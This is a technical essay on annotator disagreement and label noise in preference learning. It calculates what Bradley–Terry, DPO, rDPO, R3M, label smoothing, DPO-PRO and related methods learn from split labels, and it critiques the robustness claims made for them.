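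An annotator can prefer an answer that contains an error without having made one. In the last example, the user wanted an algorithm for finding a generator of a group of integers, and one answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who preferred that answer may have missed the mistake, or may have noticed it and thought the other answer was worse. Zhang and colleagues allow for both. The 14 and 24 percent therefore indicate where annotators were most likely to make mistakes, but not how often they did.

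None of the ten categories covers annotator carelessness. If somebody misread the screen and chose the wrong necklace answer, the coders would still see one long answer and one short one, and would probably record verbosity. They seem to have inferred the causes from the prompts and answers rather than from the annotators' reasons. The study shows that contested pairs usually give people a sensible reason to disagree. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. Coding a sample of uncontested pairs in the same way would test this. If verbosity were just as common in those pairs, it would explain little about why people disagree.

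*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a position paper by Xu, Santosh and Plank, goes further, citing the study as evidence that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25 percent of the disagreements. The figure seems to come from Zhang and colleagues' statement that factors such as verbosity, complexity and vague prompts influence more than 75 percent of them. But an annotator can also misread the screen when two responses differ in length, and disagreements outside the 75 percent need not involve a mistake.

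### Why more labels may not settle it

Suppose a developer has 1,000 similar questions about gifts, each with a short answer, a long answer and one label, and 700 of the labels favour the short answer. Everybody might prefer short answers, with annotators pressing the wrong button 30 percent of the time, or annotators might make no mistakes and 30 percent of people might prefer long answers. Both cases produce the same expected data, so a Bradley–Terry model fits both with a margin of log(70/30), or about 0.85. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only anonymous forced choices to distinguish two such cases must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

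Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) prove in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* that three independent labels per item are necessary and sufficient to recover error rates without knowing the true labels.

Two labels per pair are too few because a choice between two answers involves three unknowns: how often the short answer is truly better, how often annotators err when it is, and how often they err when it isn't. One label per pair provides one number, the share of labels for the short answer. Two labels provide two, such as the share of pairs with two votes for the short answer and the share with one. Three labels provide three. Having enough numbers doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but Liu and colleagues show that one exists here, using a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s.

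The first two rows below use the error rates from their example. The third describes a population with divided tastes. In all three rows, 70 percent of individual labels favour the short answer. The columns give the expected share of pairs on which all three, two, one or none of the three labels favour it.

| What produces the labels | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The short answer is always right, and annotators err 30% of the time | 34% | 44% | 19% | 3% |
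| The short answer is right on 70% of pairs, and annotators err 10% of the time on those and 23% on the rest | 51% | 21% | 14% | 14% |
| 70% of people prefer the short answer on every pair, and nobody errs | 34% | 44% | 19% | 3% |

With three labels per pair, we can distinguish the second case from the first, because annotators who report the same truth tend to agree. The first and third cases still look alike, because each new annotator has a 70 percent chance of choosing the short answer in both, whether the other 30 percent comes from slips or from taste. Collecting three hundred labels per pair would measure the 70 percent more precisely but wouldn't reveal its cause.

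The theorem doesn't help here because it assumes that every item has one hidden true label, which all its annotators are trying to report. From three labels per item, we can tell how often annotators miss the true label if there is one, but not whether there is one.

The other assumptions are also demanding. Labels must be better than guesses, and each answer must have some chance of being the true winner. A developer also needs many similar items, since three labels on a single pair reveal very little. Most importantly, annotators' errors must be independent given the true answer. If annotators all favor long answers, they will make the same mistakes, and their agreement will look like accuracy. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves for a related problem that three labels are no longer enough without this independence.

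Liu and colleagues also assume that all annotators have the same error rates, but real annotators differ. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the four annotators of one dataset used the labels in different proportions. The assumption is a smaller problem, because Kruskal's theorem permits a separate error rate for each annotator if the dataset records who gave each label.

### Are R3M's flagged labels errors?

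Bukharin and colleagues had one label per pair when they applied R3M to human data. Their evidence that the flagged labels were errors is that Claude 3 agreed with those labels less often than with the rest. They concluded from this that R3M "effectively identifies outliers".

A minority opinion would produce the same result. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer short answers to gift questions, 20 percent prefer long ones, and every label is honest. A well-fitted reward model gives each label for a long answer a probability of 20 percent. With λ = 0.75, R3M flags any label with a probability below 25 percent, so it flags all the labels for long answers and none of the others. If Claude shares the majority's taste, it will agree with every unflagged label and reject every flagged one, just as it would if the 20 percent were slips.

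Claude might have weakened this objection by declining to pick a side on contested pairs, but LLM judges usually pick one. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an LLM judge named a winner on 73 percent of the MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed and on 76 percent of those where they significantly preferred opposite answers. On HelpSteer2, both figures were about 65 percent.

Judges can also favour one kind of answer. On contested pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge in Zhang and colleagues' study chose the complying answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. The prompts for these pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, part of the dialogue dataset that Bukharin and colleagues used. Claude 3 may have a different tendency, but its disagreement with an annotator who favoured a refusal would not show that the annotator had made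 a mistake.

R3M's detection is better supported in the robot experiments, where flagged labels contradicted the known reward much more often than unflagged ones. But a computer program generated those labels from a single reward, so none of them could reflect an honest minority preference.

Sending the flagged pairs to new annotators working under the same conditions would not resolve the matter either. About 20 percent of the new labels would favour the long answer whether the original 20 percent were mistakes or real preferences, so the original annotators are the ones to ask.

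### Asking the same person again

The table below shows four ways in which labels could split 70–30, and what would happen if researchers went back to the annotators. The last column is a prediction for people who first read one another's reasons.

| Cause of the 70–30 division | Two people disagree | One person later gives a different label | Minority annotators withdraw their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
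| Random slips | 42% | 42% | Usually |
| Everybody is torn, with a lean towards the short answer | 42% | 42% | Seldom |
| People have settled but different tastes | 42% | 0% | Seldom |
| 30% of people have missed a factual error | 42% | 0% | Usually |

A retest separates passing causes from lasting ones. Saravanan and colleagues give an exact formula for this:

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement between two labels from one person) = τ/2.

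Each choice of the short answer scores +1 and each choice of the long one scores −1. τ is the variance, across annotators, of each annotator's average score over many repetitions. In the first two rows of the table, everyone has the same average, so τ is zero. In the last two, τ is 0.84, twice the gap of 42 percentage points. The researchers also prove that an option to abstain reveals how many people would rather not choose, which retests cannot reveal.

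Estimating τ for a single pair takes many labels. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee would require about 9,000 retests of one pair to reach 95 percent confidence at the differences used in their simulations. The simulations used at most 64 retests, along with 512 ordinary labels, but nobody would collect even that many for every pair in a preference dataset.

Estimating an average over the whole dataset takes far fewer labels. If two people label each of 1,000 pairs and one of them labels it again later, the average gap will have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A developer could then estimate how much of the disagreement lasts, but not on which pairs. The formula also assumes that the second label is independent of the first. Annotators who remember their earlier answer will tend to repeat it, which makes disagreement look more lasting than it is.

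Existing retests, such as Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, suggest that passing variation is common. It doesn't seem to come from a small group of bad annotators, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that their measure of inconsistency varied smoothly across people, with no separate cluster that a developer could remove.

Lasting variation is harder to interpret, because a stable difference between annotators can also be a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors in a set of labels into item difficulty, stable differences between annotators, and passing lapses. In one of its illustrations, two people each judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One says "true" both times, and the other, who lacks medical expertise, wrongly says "false" both times.

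If the question were which necklace answer is better, the same pattern of labels could record two valid preferences. Chew and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their model, in which each annotator has their own true label, and a diagnostic for judging which version better suits a task. They found evidence of all three kinds of variation in VariErr, a dataset in which annotators also judged their own reasons.

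### Asking for reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The annotators could choose several labels for each of the 500 items, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. At least a month later, they saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without names, and said whether each one made sense for its label.

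The researchers count an item's label as an error if no annotator who gave it still stands by their explanation. For an item about Jesuits in Asia, one annotator marked the second sentence as following from the first because both suggested "that the speaker does not understand". The explanation has nothing to do with the item, and all four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it. Almost any definition of error would include a misplaced explanation like this.

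Another case was less clear. In the first sentence, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and in the second they could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected that reasoning. The label is therefore an error under the researchers' definition, although two of the other three annotators thought it was justified.

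When annotators reconsidered their own explanations, they stood by 89 percent of them. Of the 878 different labels given to the items, 129, or 15 percent, turned out to be errors. Removing the explanations that annotators no longer accepted raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect, and reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Mistakes had caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained.

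These figures don't show how many preference labels are mistakes. The items came from a collection chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, and the annotators were three or more language specialists rather than crowdworkers. Some annotators may also have withdrawn a reasonable label because the other explanations persuaded them. VariErr does offer a method, and it doesn't require very much extra time. The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, compared with 26 for the first.

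Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the same errors. Established detection methods, including one that tracks how a model learns each label during training, did much worse than GPT-4, which did worse than people. R3M and similar methods may have the same weakness, since they also look for labels that fit a model badly. They add that planted errors are known to be easier to spot than real ones, so a method that succeeds on randomly flipped labels may not succeed on real mistakes.

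*EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models can write and check the explanations themselves. That would make the method cheaper, but a model's explanation is only a reason somebody could have had for a label, so it can't show that the annotator pressed the wrong button.

Explanations will also be less decisive for preferences than for logic. Other people can question a reason like "The recipient will want details", but they cannot check "I like short answers", and the annotator who wrote it will almost certainly still accept it a month later. When a label rests on personal taste, the method can confirm that the annotator meant it, which rules out a slip, but cannot show whether the developer should train on that taste.

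### Bringing in an expert

Experts are most useful where an answer can be checked for errors. A mathematician could quickly settle whether the Sieve of Eratosthenes finds generators, and annotators who had missed the mistake would probably change their labels. But experts can also misread, as some of the AI safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study did.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest identifying what kind of question annotators are answering before interpreting their disagreements. They distinguish between features that anybody can observe, such as a word count, patterns that guidelines can define but that leave some room for doubt, and judgements that depend on people's backgrounds and beliefs. They would treat disagreement about a word count as noise and preserve disagreement about whether a remark is sexist. They still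 expect some noise in subjective tasks, and recommend training annotators and running a small pilot to examine each disagreement and fix any that come from the instructions.

A single preference label often depends on three kinds of judgement. An annotator comparing two medical answers may have to check a dose, judge whether the explanation is complete, and decide how blunt a doctor should be. An expert can correct a mistake about the dose and better judge whether the explanation is complete, but has no special authority on how blunt a doctor should be.

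Pressing annotators to agree on that third kind of judgement can make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll recount a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using a scheme designed to produce high agreement. The scheme did produce high agreement, but it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

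## What each method learns from a pair that divides people 60 to 40

A training method assigns a margin to every pair, even when nobody has explained why people disagree about it. Suppose a very large number of people compare two answers, A and B, and 60 percent choose A. Suppose also that the margin can take whatever value minimises the loss, unaffected by other pairs. The published losses then determine what each method learns. The figures below are calculated from those losses, not taken from the papers' reported results.

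Write m for the margin in favour of A and s = σ(m) for the share of people the model expects to choose A. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, each label for A raises the margin with a pull of 1 − s, and each label for B lowers it with a pull of s. At the best fit the two sides balance:

0.6 × (1 − s) = 0.4 × s, so s = 0.6.

The margin is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. DPO, which uses the same loss, gives the same margin, as does training with a soft label of 60 percent. More generally, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising this loss recovers the actual share for every pair, provided that some set of scores can produce all those shares at once. This condition always holds for a single pair.

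### Votes, filters and flip corrections

A majority vote replaces all the labels with one label for A. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, so the learned share for A moves towards 100 percent. A small group of annotators can also produce a majority for B. With five annotators, the chance of this is about 32 percent, and when it happens, training pushes the margin towards B without limit.

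Filtering can have the same effect as a majority vote. The filtering baseline that Bukharin and colleagues tested against R3M discards labels whose learned margin falls below a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it discards all of the 40 percent of labels that favour B. Mandal and colleagues proposed a different defence, trimmed maximum likelihood, which removes only a fixed fraction of the labels. If that fraction is 10 percent, 60 labels for A and 30 for B remain out of every 100, and the learned share for A is 67 percent.

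Label smoothing moves the target share from 60 percent towards an even split. With ε = 0.1, the target is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58 percent.

rDPO moves it the other way. If a share p of the labels favour A, the average rDPO loss is

[(p − ε) L(m) + (1 − p − ε) L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The two weights add up to one, so the learned share is the weight on L(m):

s = (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For p = 0.6, this gives a learned share of 62.5 percent at ε = 0.1 and 75 percent at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4 the weight on L(−m) is zero, and no finite margin minimises the loss. Above 0.4 that weight is negative, so the loss can fall without limit. Training directly on the flip formula gives the same learned shares up to ε = 0.4. Above 0.4 the margin still grows without limit, but the loss stays bounded.

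These corrections are right if the assumed slips really happened. If 75 percent of people prefer A and 30 percent of labels flip at random, 60 percent of the labels in the dataset will be for A. But Chowdhury and colleagues also count ambiguous pairs as noise, and the labels on those pairs may contain no slips.

### R3M above and below λ = 0.6

R3M caps each label's pull at λ, so the balance becomes

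0.6 × min(1 − s, λ) = 0.4 × min(s, λ).

If λ is at least 0.6, neither cap matters at s = 0.6, and R3M learns the same 60 percent as ordinary training. If λ is lower, the cap limits the labels for B but not those for A. The balance is then 0.6 × (1 − s) = 0.4 × λ. For any majority share p above λ, the learned share is

s = 1 − λ(1 − p)/p.

The predicted probability for A is then 80 percent at λ = 0.3 and 93 percent at λ = 0.1, and R3M flags every label for B. At λ = 0.3, for example, it flags any label with a predicted probability below 70 percent, and each label for B has a probability of 20 percent. The flagged share of this single pair's labels jumps from zero to 40 percent as λ falls below 0.6, whereas Bukharin and colleagues describe λ as changing the number of flagged labels gradually.

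In their language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.65 to 0.85 for summarization and from 0.75 to 0.85 for dialogue. All of these values leave a 60–40 pair unchanged, and they would sharpen more lopsided pairs only a little. With λ = 0.75, for example, an 80–20 split becomes 81–19.

For the robots, the researchers tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose one below 0.6 in 20 of the 27 combinations of robot and noise. At values below 0.6, R3M acts like a softened majority vote among similar pairs. This is useful when a known reward makes one movement better and the minority labels are wrong, as in those experiments. It would be harder to justify for the necklace answers.

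When a pair splits people exactly 50–50, R3M learns 50 percent if λ is at or above one half. With λ = 0.3, both kinds of label hit the cap whenever s lies between 30 and 70 percent, and their pulls cancel. Every share in that range fits equally well, so the result depends on where training starts and what other pairs do to the scores. R3M also flags every label on the pair, for both A and B, when s is inside the range. With the same λ, the best fit for A is 71 percent if the split shifts to 51–49 and 29 percent if it shifts to 49–51.

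### A gap and a spread

A mean-variance model can also learn 60 percent, but many combinations of means and variances produce it. The model predicts Φ(gap/spread), where the gap is the difference between the two means and the spread is the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws. A ratio of about 0.25 gives 60 percent, so a gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 fits as well as a gap of 1 with a spread of 4.

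The first version describes people who are mostly close to indifferent, and the second describes people with strong views on both sides. Graded labels can tell them apart. With the cut-offs that Zhang and colleagues use for ties and for slight and significant preferences, the two versions predict these labels:

| Gap | Spread | B significantly better | B slightly better | Tie | A slightly better | A significantly better |
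|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 4% | 19% | 37% | 30% | 11% |
| 1 | 4 | 27% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 45% |

A developer who collects only forced choices would see a 60 to 40 split in both cases and need labels on other pairs to separate the gap from the spread.

### When a quarter of people call it a tie

Now let annotators call a tie, and suppose 45 percent choose A, 30 percent choose B and 25 percent call it a tie. In Davidson's model, ties leave the odds of A winning rather than B at 45 to 30, so m is log 1.5, the same margin of 0.41 that ordinary training learns from a 60–40 split. The ties determine the other parameter:

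ν = 0.25 / (2 × √(0.45 × 0.30)) = 0.34.

The Rao–Kupper model, which gives ties more weight, learns a margin of 0.32 from the same labels. That margin corresponds to 58 percent for A if ties were not allowed.

Davidson's model keeps the 60–40 ratio only if ν is fitted to the data. Chen and colleagues fixed ν at 1 in their DPO experiments, assuming that equally good answers tie half the time. The best-fitting margin then satisfies tanh(m/4) = 0.45 − 0.30, which gives m = 0.60 and a ratio of 65 to 35. Because this model predicts that close answers tie about half the time, a tie rate of only 25 percent increases the estimated gap between the answers.

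Many developers leave out close pairs, so a 60–40 pair might never reach the training set. Chen and colleagues cite the Llama 3 team, which discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO, and the Qwen2 team, which used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred of several answers.

### From a learned share to the answers people see

Learning that 60 percent of people prefer A doesn't mean that the language model will give A 60 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues give the formula for an ideal DPO model. Training multiplies the starting odds of producing A rather than B by

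[s / (1 − s)]^(1/β).

The last column of the table uses β = 0.1.

| Method | Learned share for A | Margin | Odds of producing A rather than B multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry or DPO | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| Majority vote, or filtering at zero | towards 100% | no limit | no limit |
| Trimming, 10% removed | 67% | 0.69 | 1,000 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 62.5% | 0.51 | 165 |
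| rDPO, ε = 0.3 | 75% | 1.10 | 59,000 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.4 | towards 100% | no limit | no limit |
| R3M, λ = 0.75 | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| R3M, λ = 0.3 | 80% | 1.39 | 1 million |
| R3M, λ = 0.1 | 93% | 2.64 | 290 billion |
| Davidson, 25% ties, ν fitted | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| Rao–Kupper, 25% ties, α fitted | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |

The mean-variance model is missing because its forced-choice labels determine only the ratio of the gap to the spread. What the language model then learns depends on how the developer turns the gap and spread into a reward.

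If A and B start out equally likely, ordinary DPO will produce A in 98 percent of the cases where it produces either of them with β = 0.1, and in 60 percent with β = 1. An accurate margin can therefore still produce a model that almost always gives the majority's preferred answer. At β = 0.1, A's share is 96 percent even with label smoothing, so the methods differ less in which answer people see than in how far they move the model from its starting point. The differences in A's share are easier to see at β = 1, where training changes the model less. There, the share would range from 58 percent for label smoothing to 93 percent for R3M with λ = 0.1.

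### Indifference and strong opposition

The outlier view can be defended against the charge that it ignores weak preferences. If everybody finds A slightly better, hardly cares, and picks it six times in ten, a margin of 0.41 describes them well. The Bradley–Terry model already represents such mild indifference, and R3M does not change this at the settings used for language. On a 50–50 pair, the best margin is zero and an ideal DPO model keeps its starting odds, which is sensible if people don't mind which answer they get.

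A 60–40 split can come from very different groups of people. Saravanan and colleagues calculate that, if people with no preference choose at random, they could make up anywhere from none to 80 percent of annotators. If 80 percent have no preference, half of them choose A, and the other 20 percent of annotators always choose A, which adds up to 60 percent. If everyone has a preference, 60 percent firmly prefer A and 40 percent firmly prefer B. Saravanan and colleagues match such cases to different remedies. A developer might average out temporary noise, personalise answers for people with lasting differences, and ask again or abstain when many people have no preference.

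Forced choices also don't record how strongly people feel. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, any preference counts as one vote, however strong, and indifference counts as half a vote for each answer. The following invented example has three answers and two possible populations, with values out of 10.

| Population | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: everybody | 7 | 7 | 7 |
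| Opposed: first half | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Opposed: second half | 0 | 10 | 6 |

In both populations, people split 50–50 on all three pairs, so ordinary training gives every answer the same score. Label smoothing and rDPO also learn 50 percent on each pair, whatever ε is. A mean-variance model trained on forced choices can fit the labels with equal means and any spreads, so even the labels on other pairs don't determine the spreads.

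In the indifferent population, it doesn't matter which answer the model gives. In the opposed population, A and B are each worth 5 points on average but nothing to half the people, while C is worth 6 to everyone. A developer who knew this would probably choose C, but the forced choices provide no evidence for it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that standard DPO has the same limitation. If annotators could report ties and strengths of preference, indifferent people would call every pair a tie, while opposed people would report strong preferences in both directions.

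The same contrast can arise within one person. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes people who judge by several priorities at once and can't always trade one against another. Its examples come from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about which of two groups a runaway trolley should hit. Someone deciding whether to spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has no reason to favour either, but has strong reasons on both sides when the choice is between their mother and 1,000 strangers. If, when forced to choose, they picked each option half the time in both cases, a Bradley–Terry model would learn a margin of zero for both.

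Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are a special case of their own model, in which all the evidence is reduced to one difference in scores and indecision is treated as noise around it. In simulations, they found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. This helped even when a single response covered both indifference and conflict. When simulated people had to choose and resolved their indecision in ways that did not match the learner's assumptions, the losses were large on some measures and modest on others.

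### Where real training departs from the example

A real reward model can't choose each margin freely, because the same network scores every answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this pulled the model's predictions for clear preferences and ties closer together. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all of MultiPref's labels gave its favoured answer an average probability of 67 percent on pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice. With free margins and many annotators, that figure would be close to 100 percent. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the model gave an average of 58 percent, when the figure should be near 50.

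Even an unlimited network can fail to learn a 60 to 40 split if no set of scores fits the preferences. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry scores are all equal, and the model learns 50 percent for every pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases training finds the closest fit, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If annotators compared A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the model would learn 59 percent for A over B, even though no one's opinion had changed.

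PLC-DPO's result for a 60–40 pair varies because its weights depend on the margins of other pairs. If the mean and standard deviation of those margins are again both 0.5, and this pair has its ordinary margin of 0.41, Cho and colleagues' default settings with equal starting weights give each label for B a 99 percent weight for being a flip. The method would then largely reverse the minority's labels, even if all of them were honest.

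Most datasets have one label per pair, and the calculations then apply only to groups of pairs that the network treats as alike. If the network is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, every pair looks unanimous. Ordinary DPO, rDPO and R3M then increase each margin without limit in favour of the answer the annotator chose. Only label smoothing, which understated the majority in the table, stops at a finite margin.

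## What a claim of robustness covers under each view

Researchers describe both label smoothing and rDPO as robust, but on a pair split 60–40, label smoothing shrinks the majority and rDPO enlarges it. Calling a method robust means little unless researchers specify the target it should recover, what may go wrong with the labels, and how to measure success.

Bukharin and colleagues make two claims of robustness for R3M. In their theorem, the target is one true reward, the disturbances are a limited number of outlier labels, and the measure is the squared error of the scores. In their language experiments, the disturbances are whatever errors the human labels contain, sometimes with random flips added, and the measure is the trained model's win rate as judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. The theorem doesn't predict this win rate, which in turn doesn't prove that the scores are accurate.

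The five views fill in the three parts differently:

| View | Target | Disturbances | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few labels are wrong | The true preference on each pair | Slips, carelessness, sabotage | Agreement with known right answers or clean labels |
| Labels are draws from a range of opinions | The share of people who prefer each answer, and how strongly | An unrepresentative sample of annotators | Match with the opinions of people who gave no training labels |
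| Indecision is an answer | The chance that people choose each answer or decline | Forms that force a choice | Correct predictions of when people decline |
| Some labels record no settled preference | Opinions that people hold consistently | Wording, answer order, passing moods | The same result after researchers repeat or reword the question |
| The standard is at fault | Judgements under a stated standard | Different readings of the instruction | The same result from annotators who understand the standard in the same way |

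A method that turns an 80–20 split in preference labels into near-certainty is robust in the sense of the table's first row if the 20 percent are mistakes, but it fails in the sense of the second row if they reflect real preferences.

### Why more data may not help R3M

R3M's error bound contains the term 4s/n, where s is the number of outlier labels and n is the total number of labels. The table compares a case where s is fixed with a case where outliers make up 39 percent of the data, the share of MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues counted as contested.

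| Labels | 4s/n with 39% outliers | 4s/n with 3,900 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 100,000 | 1.56 | 0.156 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.56 | 0.0156 |

With a constant share, this part of the bound never shrinks, and its factor of 4/γ² is at least 64, so the bound on the squared error stays above 100. The constants are so loose that if the theorem's limits on the scores and the corrections are both set to 1, the bound is about 1,100, although the limit on the scores already keeps their squared error below 8. The bound is then not useful, but this doesn't prove that R3M's actual error is large.

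A simpler example shows that an error can persist as the dataset grows. Suppose the true margin is 1, so 73 percent of labels should favour the short necklace answer, but a tenth of all labels are wrongly switched from the short answer to the long one. The recorded share is then 63 percent and the fitted margin is 0.54, whether the dataset has ten thousand labels or a million. R3M learns the same margin at the theorem's setting, where it is equivalent to ordinary training.

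A contested pair also doesn't necessarily contain an outlier. If everybody is indifferent and picks at random, four annotators will disagree on seven pairs in eight, yet a margin of zero fits the labels without corrections. Zhang and colleagues required at least one significant preference, which excludes many near ties but perhaps not all. Even when people firmly disagree on a pair, only one or two of the four labels go against the others. If we ignore ties, 39 percent of pairs therefore corresponds to between 10 and 20 percent of labels. At 10 percent, 4s/n is 0.4, which is smaller but still doesn't shrink as n grows.

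Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can slow learning when they are not sparse. They add that, in their experiments, R3M withstood a wide range of disturbances, some of which may not have been sparse.

### What flipped labels can test

Many robustness experiments reverse some labels at random and check how much worse the trained model becomes. On a pair that splits people 60 to 40, reversing 10 percent of the labels leaves a split of 58 to 42. A method that recovers the 60 to 40 split is robust to these flips. But the original labels serve as the clean reference, so the experiment can't show whether the 40 percent were mistakes, minority tastes or guesses. Flipping labels also doesn't make annotators more ambivalent or the instruction less clear, so the experiment doesn't test robustness to either.

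A method that handles random flips well may not even handle other kinds of flips well. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained a small Llama model on flipped labels and tested it on clean ones. rDPO did best when the flips were random. When they instead flipped the pairs with the largest margins, Dr.DPO, another robust version of DPO, did well at low flip rates, and their own method did best at high ones.

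At very high flip rates, a method can score better by learning less from the labels. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, tested their method, DPO-PRO, at flip rates of 30 and 60 percent. A 60 percent flip rate reverses the majority preference. If 90 percent of labels favoured answer A before flipping, only 42 percent do afterwards, so a method that learned perfectly from them would prefer the worse answer. Without flips, the most cautious version of DPO-PRO had the lowest win rate of all the methods (27 percent, against 30 for DPO), but at a flip rate of 60 percent it had the highest (24 against 22).

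A flip rate of 30 percent is a fairer test. Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beat the other methods at every noise level when a reward model was the judge, but in their own results at 30 percent, Dr.DPO scored 29.1 percent and the best version of DPO-PRO scored 27.8 percent.

### Training for the worst nearby distribution

DPO-PRO is a form of distributionally robust training. The developer defines a set of distributions close to the training data and trains the model for the worst of them, without specifying how errors arise. The set determines which disturbances the method covers. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lets the mix of prompts change. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lets prompts, answers and labels change together.

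Kim and colleagues object that the broader approach prepares a model for prompts it will hardly ever see. They allow only the labels to change, because developers control the prompts and answers, while more data is unlikely to remove human subjectivity and inconsistency. If a share q of the labels on a pair favours A, DPO-PRO considers every share p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

where ρ sets the degree of caution. Unless the worst share reaches 0 or 1, training for it adds a penalty of √(ρ q(1 − q)) × |m| to the ordinary loss, where m is the margin. The penalty is strongest on evenly split pairs. When A has the majority, the best-fitting share for A is q − √(ρ q(1 − q)), or 50 percent if that is higher.

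With ρ = 0.1, the highest value in the main experiment, a 60–40 split becomes 50–50, an 80–20 split becomes 67–33, and a 95–5 split becomes 88–12. Any pair with a majority below about 65 percent gets a margin of zero. This is a sensible precaution if a narrow majority is weak evidence, but it would be wrong for a developer who wants to reproduce the 60–40 split. It also treats a real difference of taste the same as random guesses.

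The protection also disappears when each pair has only one label, which is the usual case. Then q is 0 or 1, the penalty is zero, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO, as Kim and colleagues point out. To keep the protection, developers would need to collect more labels, smooth the ones they have, or estimate q with a model. In the main experiment, a reward model supplied the probabilities and the researchers then mixed in the flips, so the results don't show how DPO-PRO handles disagreement between people.

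A second experiment gave the language model unclear instructions for writing a scoring rule to decide which users of a maternal health service received phone calls. One instruction was to prioritise "midday calls". After DPO, the model counted both 10:30–12:30 and 12:30–3:00 as midday, whereas after DPO-PRO it counted only the later period. Kim and colleagues present this as caution, but a narrow reading can also be wrong, and asking the health worker would resolve the ambiguity. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35 to 64 percent when the researchers made the labels noisier, which suggests a great deal of random variation in the results.

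Jian and Yang's TPO covers changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts and the preferences. For preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction ρ of each label's probability could belong to the opposite answer. When the margin is positive, this gives the same loss as label-smoothed DPO, with ρ in place of ε. Unlike DPO-PRO, TPO makes the same allowance for contested and unanimous pairs within a group.

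Jian and Yang simulated a change in preferences by altering the mixture of two reward functions, then measured how often a small Qwen model ranked two answers correctly. Accuracy was 82.9 percent with DPO and 85.4 percent with the full method. On its own, the component for uncertain preferences reached only 83.3 percent, while the component for changes in prompts reached 85.0 percent. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore seems to have come from the prompt component, which was not designed to handle changed preferences.

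### How badly training can serve a divided population

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited honest comparisons can't always identify the answer with the highest average value. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use "distortion" to measure how much value users can lose as a result. Distortion is the highest average value a model could give its users, divided by the average value the trained model gives them, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average value they could have had.

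In their model, each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between A and B according to the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × [value of A − value of B]).

Here β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99 percent of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some distortion is unavoidable, using a population like this invented one:

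| Share of people | Value of answer A | Value of every other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.1 |

At β = 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the few people who love it nearly always choose it and the rest choose it slightly less than half the time. Every other pair also splits evenly. The labels therefore don't distinguish A, even though its average value is 0.20 and any other answer's is 0.08. If there are many answers, a method will find A only by luck, and users will usually get 40% of the average value they could have had.

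If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

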